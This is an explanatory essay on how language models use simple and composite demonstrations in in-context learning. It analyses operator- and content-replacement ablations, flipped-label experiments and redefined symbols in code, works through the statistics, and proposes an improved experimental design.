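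A consistent order can even make simple demonstrations useful. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers on sequences that always demonstrated one operation, then another, then the two combined. Each operation raised a fixed number to the power of the input and kept the remainder after division by 59. With 2 and then 6 as the fixed numbers, an input of 3 gives 2³ = 8, and then 6⁸, which leaves a remainder of 4. On the first composite query, before any composite demonstration, these models made far fewer errors than models trained without this layout. The test used pairs of fixed numbers that had not occurred together in training.

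To check that the simple demonstrations were responsible, Lee and colleagues took them from a different pair of fixed numbers. Models trained with only a few composite demonstrations per sequence then failed on the combination, even with correct composite demonstrations in the prompt. A model trained with sixteen composite demonstrations and only four of each operation did recover slightly, so it had learned to rely partly on the composite ones. Transformers can therefore use simple demonstrations well, at least if training rewards this and the layout shows which operation comes first. The shuffled prompts of Liu and colleagues didn't show that order. In *Skills-in-Context*, Chen, Pan and colleagues also found it crucial to put the basic skills and composite demonstrations in the same prompt, but their composite demonstrations were explicitly grounded in those skills.

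## Replacing the content or the operator in the demonstrations

Extra simple demonstrations usually lower a model's accuracy on composite queries, so the model must be using them somehow. Liu and colleagues ran a further experiment to find out whether operators or content connect these demonstrations to a query such as `* Rich Humble #`. The operators match because `* Dry Lie` and `Sad Less #` each share a symbol with the query. The content matches because the simple demonstrations show the same two operations that the composite demonstrations combine. An ordinary prompt can't separate these explanations, since every simple demonstration with an asterisk also shows opposites. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote prompts that keep one match and remove the other.

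Replacing the content or the operator in the demonstrations is an ablation, a test that removes or replaces one part of the input to see whether behaviour depends on it. Earlier ablations showed that parts of a demonstration can matter less than expected. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported that random labels in the demonstrations barely hurt performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. *Text and Patterns* (2022) replaced items such as numbers with abstract placeholders and found little or no effect.

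### A third task as a source of parts

The replacements come from a capitalisation task, which doesn't involve opposites or swapping. Its operator is a pair of round brackets, so `( Accept Low )` becomes `ACCEPT LOW`. The choice of symbol is arbitrary, and Xu and colleagues used the same brackets to mean "swap".

Liu and colleagues took either the content or the operator of this third task and put it into the composite demonstrations. They left the simple demonstrations alone. These are the resulting prompts for opposites plus swapping, with one demonstration of each kind:

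| | Original | Content replaced | Operator replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites, alone | `* Dry Lie` → `Wet Stand` | Same | Same |
| Swap, alone | `Sad Less #` → `Less Sad` | Same | Same |
| Composite demonstration | `* Eager Proud #` → `Humble Listless` | **Changed:** `* Accept Low #` → `ACCEPT LOW` | **Changed:** `(Eager Proud)` → `Humble Listless` |
| Query | `* Rich Humble #` | Same | **Changed:** `(Rich Humble)` |
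| Answer scored as correct | `Proud Poor` | **Changed:** `RICH HUMBLE` | Same |

The experiment's prompts were longer, with two or five composite demonstrations and a varying number of simple ones. In a prompt with ten simple demonstrations of each operation and five composite ones, the replacement changes five of the 25 demonstrations.

In the content-replaced prompt, the composite demonstration keeps both operators, but its output no longer follows the rules in the simple demonstrations. Under those rules, `* Accept Low #` should give something like High Reject. The demonstration gives `ACCEPT LOW` instead, so the asterisk and hash sign together now appear with capitalization. The important change is in how the output relates to the input. The new input words probably matter little, because Accept Low is as ordinary a pair as Eager Proud and both of its words have opposites.

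The query is the same as before, but the answer key follows the altered composite demonstrations, so only `RICH HUMBLE` counts as correct. `Proud Poor`, the right answer to the original prompt, now counts as an error, as do `Poor Proud` and `Humble Rich`, which each apply only one of the two operations.

The operator-replaced prompt instead keeps the words of the composite demonstration, which still shows opposites and a swap, but replaces both symbols with a pair of brackets. The query must also use brackets in place of its asterisk and hash sign, so that it matches the composite demonstrations. Otherwise it would share operators only with the simple demonstrations, and the model would have to combine those operators without a matching composite demonstration. That would be a different test, close to the one in which Xu and colleagues found such low scores. The correct answer is still Proud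 Poor.

The brackets now stand for the whole combination. The notation `(Rich Humble)` does not show that there are two operations, and brackets appear only in the two or five composite demonstrations. The asterisk and hash sign still appear in the prompt, but only in the simple demonstrations.

### Why the slope matters more than the level

Comparing accuracy before and after an ablation works when the correct answers stay the same, as they did in the experiment with random labels. In the content-replaced condition the correct answers change, so accuracy could rise just because the new operation is easier. Capitalising two words is much easier than taking their opposites and swapping them. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, all nine models scored between 98% and 100% on capitalising in the prompts that paired it with swapping, but between 0% and 37% on opposites plus swapping, even with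 ten composite demonstrations.

The operator-replaced condition has the same correct answer as the original, but the two accuracies aren't directly comparable. The original prompt contains ten simple demonstrations of each operation and five composite ones, and all 25 share at least one operator with the query. After the replacement, only five do. A difference in accuracy might come from having fewer matching demonstrations, and it wouldn't show whether the model was using the twenty that no longer match.

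Liu and colleagues instead looked at how accuracy changes within each condition as k grows, where k is the number of simple demonstrations per operation. If A(k) is the accuracy at a given k, the interesting quantity is a difference such as

A(30) − A(2),

or more generally the slope of the curve. With made-up figures, suppose that accuracy falls from 40% to 30% in the original condition and from 90% to 80% after the content changes. The levels are 50 percentage points apart, but the simple demonstrations do the same amount of harm in both conditions.

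The slope is also more direct evidence of what links the simple demonstrations to the query, because these demonstrations are identical in all three conditions and k counts only them. If accuracy still changes as k grows, the simple demonstrations still affect the model's answers. A flat curve after a replacement means they have lost most of their net effect on accuracy, so the replacement must have removed whatever gave them that effect.

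Counting the demonstrations that share an operator with the query gives a rough idea of what to expect from a model that goes by symbols. This is the share of composite demonstrations among them, when the prompt contains five composite demonstrations:

| Condition | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 of 9 (56%) | 5 of 25 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Content replaced | 5 of 9 (56%) | 5 of 25 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
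| Operator replaced | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |

If a model picked one of these demonstrations at random and applied the operation it shows without mistakes, its accuracy would equal these percentages. Real models give composite demonstrations much more weight than simple ones, so the decline in the first two rows should be gentler. The main experiment gave a crude estimate of 15 for this weight in Llama-7B, at which the share would fall from 95% at k = 2 to 56% at k = 30. The last row stays at 100% whatever the weight, because no simple demonstration has brackets.

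A model that relied on content should show the opposite pattern. Simple demonstrations would keep their influence in the operator-replaced prompts, because they still show the two halves of the combined operation. They would lose that influence in the content-replaced prompts, where the composite demonstrations show capitalising, which is unrelated to opposites or swapping.

### What happened to the slope

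The results were closer to the first pattern. Liu and colleagues plot accuracy against k and describe the trends in words, but they give no table of accuracies or fitted slopes, so the direction of each trend is clearer than its size.

| Condition | Do simple demonstrations share an operator with the query? | Do they show parts of the operation in the composite demonstrations? | Effect of adding more of them |
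|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | Accuracy usually falls |
| Content replaced | Yes | No | Accuracy still changes, with roughly the same downward trend |
| Operator replaced | No | Yes | Little change |

"Little change" may still include a small decline. In their more detailed results, Liu and colleagues describe the harm from extra simple demonstrations as less significant after the operator changes.

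The operator-replaced condition also helps test whether accuracy fell in the main experiment simply because the prompts got longer. Its prompts grow by exactly the same simple demonstrations, sixty of them at k = 30, and the composite demonstrations are on average just as far from the query as in the original prompts. If length or distance were enough to cause the decline, accuracy should have fallen here too. It should also have fallen if the model merely imitated the last demonstration in the prompt, since that demonstration is less often a composite one as k grows. The accuracy curves are nearly flat, which is evidence against length, distance or imitation as the main explanation for the decline.

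Random variation limits how confidently a curve can be called flat. The detailed results average over four combinations of operations, so with the usual number of prompts and four random orderings, each point for a given model and number of composite demonstrations would be based on about 1,450 answers. If those answers were independent, the standard error would be at most about 1.3 percentage points for a single point and 1.9 for the difference between two. A difference of three percentage points between the ends of a curve could therefore easily be chance. The true uncertainty may be larger, because answers to the same query under different orderings are probably correlated.

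### Which combinations and models

The detailed results cover four of the nine combinations in the main experiment:

- opposites plus past tense
- opposites plus swapping
- past tense plus swapping
- past tense plus capitalising

Liu and colleagues chose four combinations as representative and used two or five composite demonstrations per prompt. The ablation alters these demonstrations, so each prompt needs at least one. All four combinations operate on words, so the results don't cover the combinations that involve adding numbers.

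Capitalising is half of the last combination, so it can't serve as an unrelated task there. Liu and colleagues' example prompts for the replacements all use opposites plus swapping. They average accuracy over the four combinations, so the curves also don't show whether the combinations behaved alike. A steep decline on one and no decline on another would look like a moderate decline on both.

The experiment uses open models from the main experiment, which are much less capable than the systems of December 2026. Liu and colleagues note that they did not test the most powerful models of the time, such as GPT-5.

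Changing the content while keeping the operators the same altered the trend for some models but not others. Liu and colleagues accept that content plays a role in how the models use the demonstrations, but consider that role less clear and less significant than the operators'.

### The conclusion that Liu and colleagues draw

In the operator-replaced condition, the query and the composite demonstrations have a different operator from the simple demonstrations, and adding the simple ones makes little difference. This suggests to the researchers that the model makes almost no use of them, and they infer that whether a model uses a demonstration depends largely on its operators. The content-replaced condition supports this inference, since simple demonstrations still affect accuracy when they share only their operators with the rest of the prompt.

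Liu and colleagues write in their workshop slides that models "largely base on the operators to utilize the examples". They are more cautious when discussing the detailed curves, where they write that the content "may not be the main factor" and that the operator "may play an important role". Both statements describe how a model uses the demonstrations in its prompt, and neither implies that the model ignores their content.

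## Judging what the replacement experiment shows

Relying on symbols is not a fault in itself. Anyone who understood the running prompt would use the asterisk demonstrations to learn what an asterisk means and ignore demonstrations with unrelated symbols. The curves that Liu and colleagues found are therefore evidence of a fault in a model only where they differ from what an ideal learner would produce from the same prompts.

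An ideal learner considers every task that the demonstrations might be showing, and gives each one weight according to how well it fits. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, show that under certain assumptions such a learner's error shrinks with the number of demonstrations N at least as fast as

β·e^(−αN).

Here α measures how well each demonstration separates the right task from its closest alternative, and β covers whatever doesn't change with N. They illustrate α with countries and cities. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "capital" and "largest city", so they don't settle whether USA should lead to Washington or New York. "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" fit only "largest city", so the answer must be New York. In a similar test with countries and sports, the open model Qwen3-235B scored 60% after eight demonstrations that identified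 the rule, but only 20% after eight ambiguous ones.

Experiments on models can be ambiguous in the same way as "Japan → Tokyo". If rule-following and copying predict the same curve, more data of the same kind won't distinguish between them.

### Two ambiguous conditions and an informative one

When the operator is replaced, the query is `(Rich Humble)` and only the composite demonstrations have brackets. An ideal learner would work out from those demonstrations that brackets mean "take opposites and swap". The asterisk and hash demonstrations might hint at which operations are likely to come up, but a few clear composite demonstrations would make that hint redundant, so the learner's accuracy would barely change as k grows. A copier that goes by symbols would also have a flat curve, so the flat curves that Liu and colleagues found are consistent with both.

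When the content is replaced, the query is `* Rich Humble #` again, and the simple demonstrations still teach opposites and swapping. A model that learned both rules and composed them would answer Proud Poor, which the key counts as an error. If extra simple demonstrations led it to give this answer more often, its measured accuracy would fall. A copier's accuracy would fall too, because it would answer Poor Proud or Humble Rich more often. The downward curve is therefore consistent with both a model that composes and one that doesn't.

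It isn't obvious that Proud Poor is the better answer here. The composite demonstrations are direct evidence that `*` and `#` have a special meaning together, like an idiom. For a learner that already knows what each symbol does alone, the odds are

odds(idiom : composition) = prior odds × P(composite demonstrations | idiom) / P(composite demonstrations | composition).

The two hypotheses agree about each symbol alone, so the simple demonstrations are equally likely under both. The number of these demonstrations, k, therefore doesn't affect how strongly the evidence favors one hypothesis over the other. A learner that allows for idioms should answer RICH HUMBLE about as often at k = 30 as at k = 2. The decline that Liu and colleagues observed is evidence against this kind of learner, but it doesn't rule out either the copier or a composer that trusts the separate rules too much.

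The original prompts are more informative. There, the simple and composite demonstrations agree, and composing the rules gives the answer that the key accepts. Extra simple demonstrations should help a composer, or at least do no harm once it has learned the rules. Even a learner with no idea how to use them could ignore them. Liu and colleagues prove that composite demonstrations alone can be enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, a suitable learner's error is at most

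(T·ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / k_c,

where T is the number of steps and |H| is the number of operations that each step might be. The bound is too loose to say much about prompts with five composite demonstrations, but k doesn't appear in it, so it doesn't get worse as simple demonstrations are added. Accuracy that falls as k rises means that the model is using them, and using them badly.

| Condition | A model that composes the rules | A model that copies by symbol | Observed |
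|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Rises or stays level | Falls | Usually falls |
| Operator replaced | Level | Level | Roughly level |
| Content replaced | May fall, because the key rejects Proud Poor | Falls | Roughly the original decline, though not in every model |

Only the first row distinguishes the two models, and that row involves no replacement. The sorted outputs for opposites plus swapping support the same conclusion, because adding demonstrations of opposites produced more answers that took opposites without swapping.

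The replacement experiment helps explain how the simple demonstrations affect the answer. With the operator replaced, they still show opposites and swapping, but they do much less harm. So the interference seems to depend on shared notation, not just on how similar the operations are to those in the composite demonstrations. The experiment doesn't show what the model learned from the simple demonstrations, however. A model that had learned a separate rule for each symbol, but usually applied only one when both were present, could produce the same three curves.

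Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical account of the failure. They prove that a learner that treats simple and composite demonstrations as interchangeable will always do badly on some tasks, with an error proportional to how much the operations differ. This learner is an extreme case of the confusion. Real models differ from it, since they seem to give composite demonstrations much more weight than simple ones.

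### Other changes that came with the replacements

Liu and colleagues mainly changed the function in the demonstrations, from opposites and swapping to capitalising. Describing the result as a contrast between operators and "semantic content" makes it sound as if they had changed what the words mean. No condition changed the words and kept the function, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it matters that the words in a demonstration resemble those in the query. The replacement also made the composite demonstrations conflict with the simple ones, and a model's response to conflicting evidence may be a poor guide to how it uses evidence that agrees.

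Replacing the operators also changes the shape, the spacing and perhaps the tokenization of the expression. In `* Rich Humble #`, one symbol stands before the words and another after them, each set off by a space. In `(Rich Humble)`, a matching pair encloses the words with no spaces. If simple demonstrations lose their influence, the cause might be the different symbols or the different formatting.

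More importantly, the brackets remove the need to compose, because they mark the combination as a whole and the model can treat them as one new operation that changes two things. The experiment therefore compares a task with two familiar parts to a task with one new part. Putting two unfamiliar symbols in the old positions, as in `% Rich Humble @`, would have changed only the operators' identity.

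### Earlier experiments with altered labels

Experiments on labels were similarly hard to interpret. The random-label experiment in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* used 26 datasets and 12 models, ranging from one with 774 million weights to GPT-3. Replacing the right labels with random ones lowered scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other changes had larger effects. Sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the models compared, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input. The researchers concluded that demonstrations mainly convey the format, the possible labels and the kind of text to expect.

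A model trained on internet text can already tell a positive film review from a negative one, so it can ignore the demonstrated labels in these tasks and still be right. It can't know from that training that the asterisk in the running prompt means "take opposites". Random labels also make a poor test of whether a model can learn a new rule, because they don't follow one. The experiment still scored answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the demonstrated labels scored well.

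Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, instead used a consistent rule, flipping every label in the demonstrations so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. They still scored answers against the truth, so a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would get 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed them. Small models hardly changed, and even the largest original GPT-3 model fell only to about chance. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but versions of PaLM trained to follow instructions never fell clearly below chance.

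Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no prior connection to the task. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, so the large ones were better at learning a mapping from the prompt alone. This test is closer to using an asterisk and a hash sign.

Flipping labels is a cleaner test than randomising them because the two explanations predict different answers. Having only two labels also helped, since any answer that differed from the true label had to match the flipped one. In the content-replaced condition, an answer other than RICH HUMBLE could be Proud Poor, Poor Proud, Humble Rich or something else, and accuracy doesn't distinguish between them.

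Later experiments make it hard to argue that models ignore what demonstrations show. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that flipping the labels usually made performance significantly worse, at least where the models already beat chance. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) counted the flipped answer as correct, and on one group of tasks every model improved with demonstrations, including two with under 1.5 billion weights. That seems to contradict the finding that small models can't follow flipped labels, though the tasks and scoring differed.

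Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion after testing eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The main measure, a "semantic override rate", was exactly zero across thousands of predictions. But an answer counted towards it only if it matched both the true label and the flipped label, which is impossible, so even a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would have scored zero. The other figures are more informative. With flipped demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B's answers matched the flipped label on 52.6% of the film reviews in one dataset and the true label on the other 47.4%.

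A split close to half could mean that the model is guessing, or that two strong influences cancel out. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found a way to tell. They gave three base models with 3 to 4 billion weights the same twelve demonstrations twice, once with natural labels such as "animal" and "food" and once with the two words exchanged. For each prompt they measured a margin m, the log-probability of the answer that the demonstrations support minus that of the other answer. The demonstrations push the margin up in both versions. The meanings of the words push it up in the natural version and down in the exchanged one. So the two influences are

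demonstrations = (m_natural + m_exchanged) / 2,

word meanings = (m_natural − m_exchanged) / 2.

The first influence came to about 2.7 to 2.9 and the second to about 2.2 to 2.7. A margin of 2.7 makes one answer about 15 times as likely as the other, so both influences are strong, but they nearly cancel in the exchanged prompts. Gao and Gao say this is why small models don't flip. If it also applies to the older models that Wei and colleagues tested, those models may not have been ignoring the demonstrations.

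*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reproduced the random-label result in small models and then tested prompts in which all eight demonstrations had the same label. Accuracy on items of the opposite class was at most 12% in six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights. With nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on the right answer, "dog". Liu takes this as evidence against the view that models infer a task as an ideal learner would. The evidence is weak because every demonstration ended in a nonsense word, so an ideal learner would presumably expect the next answer to be one too.

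What the replacement experiment shows depends a lot on how many answers are possible. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) describes an experiment with audio-language models in which each recording was given another recording's label. Performance hardly dropped on tasks with two or four possible labels, since the model can get most of what it needs from the labels alone. It did drop on transcription, where outputs are open-ended and depend on the recording. The running prompt is more like transcription, because a model can't answer it by picking from a short list.

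Scale still seems to matter. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), sixteen demonstrations raised the accuracy of a model with 235 billion weights by 27.2% on items that conflict with what it learned in training, but by only 2.9% on ordinary items. Models with 4 and 8 billion weights gained less, and shuffling the labels made little difference to them. Most of the models in the replacement experiment are much less capable than the leading systems of December 2026, so those systems may not rely on operators in the same way.

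### A stronger design

The following design is an original proposal, not a published experiment. The correct answer is Proud Poor in every condition, so they can all use the same answer key. In each condition, the query has the same symbols as the composite demonstrations, and the experimenter adds demonstrations of opposites while holding everything else fixed.

| Condition | Composite demonstration | Added demonstration | Copying by symbol predicts | Matching by function predicts |
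|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `* Eager Proud #` | `* Dry Lie` | More Poor Proud | More Poor Proud |
| Two fresh symbols | `% Eager Proud @` | `* Dry Lie` | No change | More Poor Proud |
| One operator kept | `* Eager Proud @` | `* Dry Lie` | More Poor Proud | More Poor Proud |
| One kept, simple operators exchanged | `* Eager Proud @` | `Dry Lie #` | No change | More Poor Proud |

"Matching by function" means that the model uses a demonstration because it shows part of the combined operation, whatever symbol the demonstration uses. A model that composed the rules would give more right answers in the first and third conditions, or the same number if it had already learned the rules, and would not be misled in any of the four conditions.

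The last two conditions are the most useful. In the third, the simple demonstrations use their usual operators, the asterisk for opposites and the hash sign for swapping. In the fourth, they exchange operators, so `* Sad Less` gives `Less Sad` and `Dry Lie #` gives `Wet Stand`. The composite demonstration is correct in both conditions, because `@` must stand for whichever operation the asterisk doesn't, and the order of the two operations doesn't matter. The added demonstrations have the same words and outputs in both conditions, but they share a symbol with the query only in the third.

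The shared symbol also comes before the words in the third condition, while the unshared one in the fourth comes after them. Half the prompts should keep the hash sign instead of the asterisk, as in `% Eager Proud #`, so that position doesn't vary with the match. The experimenter should also draw the fresh symbols at random for each prompt, in case one of them has an unexpected association. Unfamiliar notation should not be a problem in itself if it is consistent, since Tong and colleagues show that the demonstrations can then outweigh it.

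A fifth condition would change the words in the composite demonstrations but keep the function. The demonstrations might use verbs, such as `* Buy Push #` with the output `Pull Sell`, while the query still uses adjectives. If the model has learned what the symbols do, this change should make no difference. If it also relies on the words being similar to those in the query, the composite demonstrations should have less influence and the model should make more single-operation errors.

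The outputs in every condition need to be sorted by operation, with an answer key that accepts any reasonable opposite. Sorting would help even with the existing content-replaced prompts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of RICH HUMBLE answers falls from 90% to 80% as k rises. Accuracy is then 80% whichever answers make up the missing ten points. If they are Proud Poor, the model is composing the simple rules, contrary to the composite demonstrations, but if they are Poor Proud and Humble Rich, it is performing single operations.

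*Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) is a precedent from robotics. It sorts robots' failures by which demonstrated task, if any, the robot completed instead of the one requested. When a robot completed another demonstrated task, that task almost always shared its object or target with the instruction. Some robots also performed demonstrated tasks when the instruction was empty. The running prompt needs the same control, a query with no symbols such as `Rich Humble`, to show which operation the model performs by default.

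*Beyond Prediction* (2026) takes a related approach to concepts, checking that the demonstrations fit only one concept and then scoring each component of that concept separately. That check matters here too, because if an added pair of words gave the same output under two operations, neither the model nor the experimenter could use it to distinguish them.

### A worked example with invented numbers

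Suppose that an experimenter writes 400 independent prompts for each of the last two conditions in the table. Each prompt runs once with 2 demonstrations of opposites and once with 22. All the figures are invented:

| Condition and number of opposites demonstrations | Proud Poor | Poor Proud | Humble Rich | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator kept, 2 | 60% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| One operator kept, 22 | 45% | 32% | 13% | 10% |
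| Operators exchanged, 2 | 60% | 14% | 16% | 10% |
| Operators exchanged, 22 | 58% | 16% | 16% | 10% |

Opposites-only answers rise by 17 percentage points when the added demonstrations share the asterisk with the query, but by only 2 when the same words and outputs come with a hash sign. This 15-point difference measures the effect of the shared symbol, and neither prompt length nor the operation shown can explain it. Correct answers fall by 15 points when the asterisk is shared, but they should have risen or stayed level if the model were composing the operations. Together, these results would be good evidence that the model uses the symbol to find a demonstration and then performs only the operation shown there.

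If opposites-only answers instead rose by 17 points in both conditions, the operation would matter but not the symbol. If right answers rose in the first condition and stayed level in the second, the model would be using the symbol as a rule-follower should, and its reliance on the operator would be a strength.

Each prompt runs twice, so the experimenter can count the prompts whose answers changed. Suppose that in the first condition 80 prompts switched to Poor Proud when the demonstrations were added and 12 switched away from it. The net change is 68 out of 400, or 17 points. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026), a study of how robots use demonstrations, estimates the standard error of such a difference as

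√(b + c) / n,

where b and c are the numbers that changed in each direction. Here it is √92 / 400, or 2.4 points. If 24 prompts switched to Poor Proud and 16 switched away in the second condition, the standard error there is 1.6 points. For the 15-point difference between conditions it is √(2.4² + 1.6²), about 2.9 points, assuming the two conditions use separate prompts. The invented effect is about five times as large as its standard error.

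Finding tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard may take a lot of screening. In the robot study, the researchers screened 73 tasks and found only 12 of suitable difficulty. The robot succeeded less than a quarter of the time on 57 of the others and more than 85% of the time on the remaining 4.

### Independent prompts and reordered ones

The standard error of an accuracy p over n independent prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 60% accuracy, it is about 4.9 percentage points for 100 prompts and 2.4 for 400. Running 100 prompts in four different orders also produces 400 answers, but they aren't independent, because a model that hasn't learned the opposite of "humble" will probably fail that query in every order.

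If answers to the same query in different orders have a correlation of ρ, then m orders of n prompts are worth about

n·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent prompts. With 100 prompts, four orders and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 160, and the standard error at 60% accuracy is 3.9 points. With a correlation of 1, the extra orders add nothing.

Liu and colleagues say in one place that they shuffled each prompt four ways, and in another that they generated a set of prompts for each of four random seeds. New prompts would be better than reshuffled ones, but the test suite had too little material for some combinations, so the four sets probably shared their queries there. The four combinations in the detailed curves have 362 prompts in total. If the repetitions added no information, the standard error could be as large as 2.6 percentage points for a single point on the curve and 3.7 for the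 difference between two, about twice what 1,450 independent answers would give. The flat curves in the operator-replaced condition could then hide a real decline of five percentage points.

A safer way to calculate the uncertainty is to resample the queries, keeping all the answers to each query together. Gao and Gao do this with pairs of prompts, drawing 4,000 resamples. *In-Context Fixation* resamples whole random seeds instead, and warns that the intervals may be slightly too narrow with 10 to 20 seeds. Four seeds would be far too few for that method, so the query is the better unit for prompts like those of Liu and colleagues.

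## Changing an operator's meaning or the subject matter

The asterisk and hash sign in the running prompt have no relevant meaning until the demonstrations define them. But language models have seen the plus sign used for addition many times. If a prompt redefines `+` as subtraction, a model that uses the familiar meaning will give a different answer from one that follows the prompt.

### Redefining the plus sign

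In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test with computer programs. They wrote a small version of the programming language C and gave each model a program, one solved example and complete formal rules for what the symbols do. The model had to work out the final value of every variable. The eleven models date from 2024 and 2025 and range from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

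In the standard version, the rules give every symbol its usual meaning. In the exchanged version, the program looks the same, but the rules exchange plus with minus, multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". In the rare-symbol version, letters from the Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords, and the operations stay as they were. This is what happens to one line of code when a is 10 and b is 3, with shapes standing in for the rare letters:

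| Version | Line of code | Meaning under the rules | Value of `ans` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | `ans = a + b` | `+` adds | 13 |
| Exchanged | `ans = a + b` | `+` subtracts | 7 |
| Rare symbols | `ans ◇ a △ b` | `◇` assigns a value, `△` adds | 13 |

A model that ignored the rules would answer 13 in the exchanged version. The solved example should also discourage that answer, because its template uses whichever symbol means addition and always gives 33 as the result for 10 and 23. The exchanged prompt therefore presumably shows `a - b` equal to 33.

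Exchanging operators' meanings doesn't necessarily make a program harder to run. One program in the collection adds up the even numbers from 3 to 8 and normally ends with 18. Its loop runs while `i <= r`, where i starts at 3 and r is 8. Under the exchanged rules, `<=` means "greater than or equal to", so the loop never starts, the total stays at 0, and a model that follows the rules has less to calculate.

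These are the scores of six models, in percent, on 162 short programs written by people, using a rule notation called K:

| Model | Standard | Exchanged | Rare symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning in writing | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |

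The standard scores are weak evidence of whether a model uses the rules, because o3-mini scored 94% and GPT-5-mini 100% without them. The random-label experiments had the same problem, because models could answer correctly from prior knowledge.

Comparing exchanged symbols with rare ones is more useful because both require the model to get a symbol's meaning from the prompt, but only a familiar symbol has an old meaning that competes with the new one. o3-mini lost 16 percentage points with rare symbols and 59 with exchanged ones, so the competing meaning probably caused most of the drop with exchanged symbols. Llama 3.3 70B shows the same effect. Writing out its reasoning raised its score from 29% to 75% on standard programs and from 12% to 56% with rare symbols, but its score with exchanged symbols stayed at 3% or 4%.

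Models fall back on the old meaning less often than these scores suggest, because one slip can make the final answer wrong. The median short program takes about 20 steps. If a model had an independent 4.4% chance of a slip at each step, it would finish about 41% of the programs correctly (0.956²⁰). o3-mini could therefore have scored 41% while handling more than 95% of the steps correctly. The calculation is crude, since many steps involve no exchanged symbol and the exchanged programs may take a different number of steps. A better estimate would come from counting how many wrong answers match the result of running the program with the symbols' ordinary meanings.

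Thimmaiah and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test whether the models had simply failed to understand the formal notation. The model had to match a rule to its plain-English description, or a description to its rule, from five options. The wrong options came mostly from closely related rules, so spotting a keyword wasn't enough. Most models scored near the maximum in all three versions. The main exceptions were Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini, which scored only about 80% to 90% when choosing rules in the more detailed of the two notations.

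This check makes it unlikely that illegible notation caused the large drops, but it doesn't show that a model can find the right rule among dozens and keep applying it. Another task came closer to testing that. Models had to list, in order, the rules that apply in programs where no variable changes until the last step. With the K rules, o3-mini fell from 93% to 65% with swapped symbols and to 84% with rare ones. The old meanings therefore interfere even when there are hardly any values to track.

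Scores also depend on how the rules are written. On exchanged programs, QwQ 32B scored 71% under K but 7% under the more detailed notation, which breaks each operation into smaller steps. o3-mini's score rose from 41% under K to 63% under the detailed notation. A score from one notation is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a model relies on familiar meanings in general.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by only three percentage points after the exchange, or about five programs out of 162. This result matters most for judging current systems, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model tested and is well behind the leading models of December 2026. A language model can therefore override the meaning of a very familiar symbol, at least in a short program. The general claim in the paper's title fits the weaker models much better.

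Gemini was less reliable on long, randomly generated programs, with a median of 794 lines. Its score fell from 69% on the standard version to 26% on the exchanged version and 49% with rare symbols. On another set of programs, with a median of 106 lines, it scored 94%, 85% and 91%. The generated programs take only slightly more steps to run than the shorter ones, about 190 compared with 180, so the size and nesting of the program seem to matter more than the number of steps.

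### Redefining a word

A later line in the same prompt can also weaken a definition. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) tested this with ordinary words on one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The prompt told the model to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and gave it a sentence to complete, such as "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". Across all 870 ordered pairs of 30 words, the redefinition raised the average probability of the substitute word ("letter" here) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the natural word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

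They then put a single sentence between the instruction and the blank, without explaining why it was there. The mouse and the letter illustrate results that are averages over all the pairs:

| Instruction | Inserted sentence | Sentence to complete | Effect of the inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | The cat chased the tiny gray ___ | Almost none; "letter" stays ahead |
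| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | The cat chased the tiny gray ___ | "Mouse" overtakes "letter" |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | She put a stamp on the envelope and mailed the ___ | "Letter" overtakes "mouse" |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | She put a stamp on the envelope and mailed the ___ | "Mouse" becomes less likely but stays ahead |

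Without the instruction, the inserted sentences made little difference. Four rewordings of the instruction, tested on 56 of the pairs, gave the same overall pattern.

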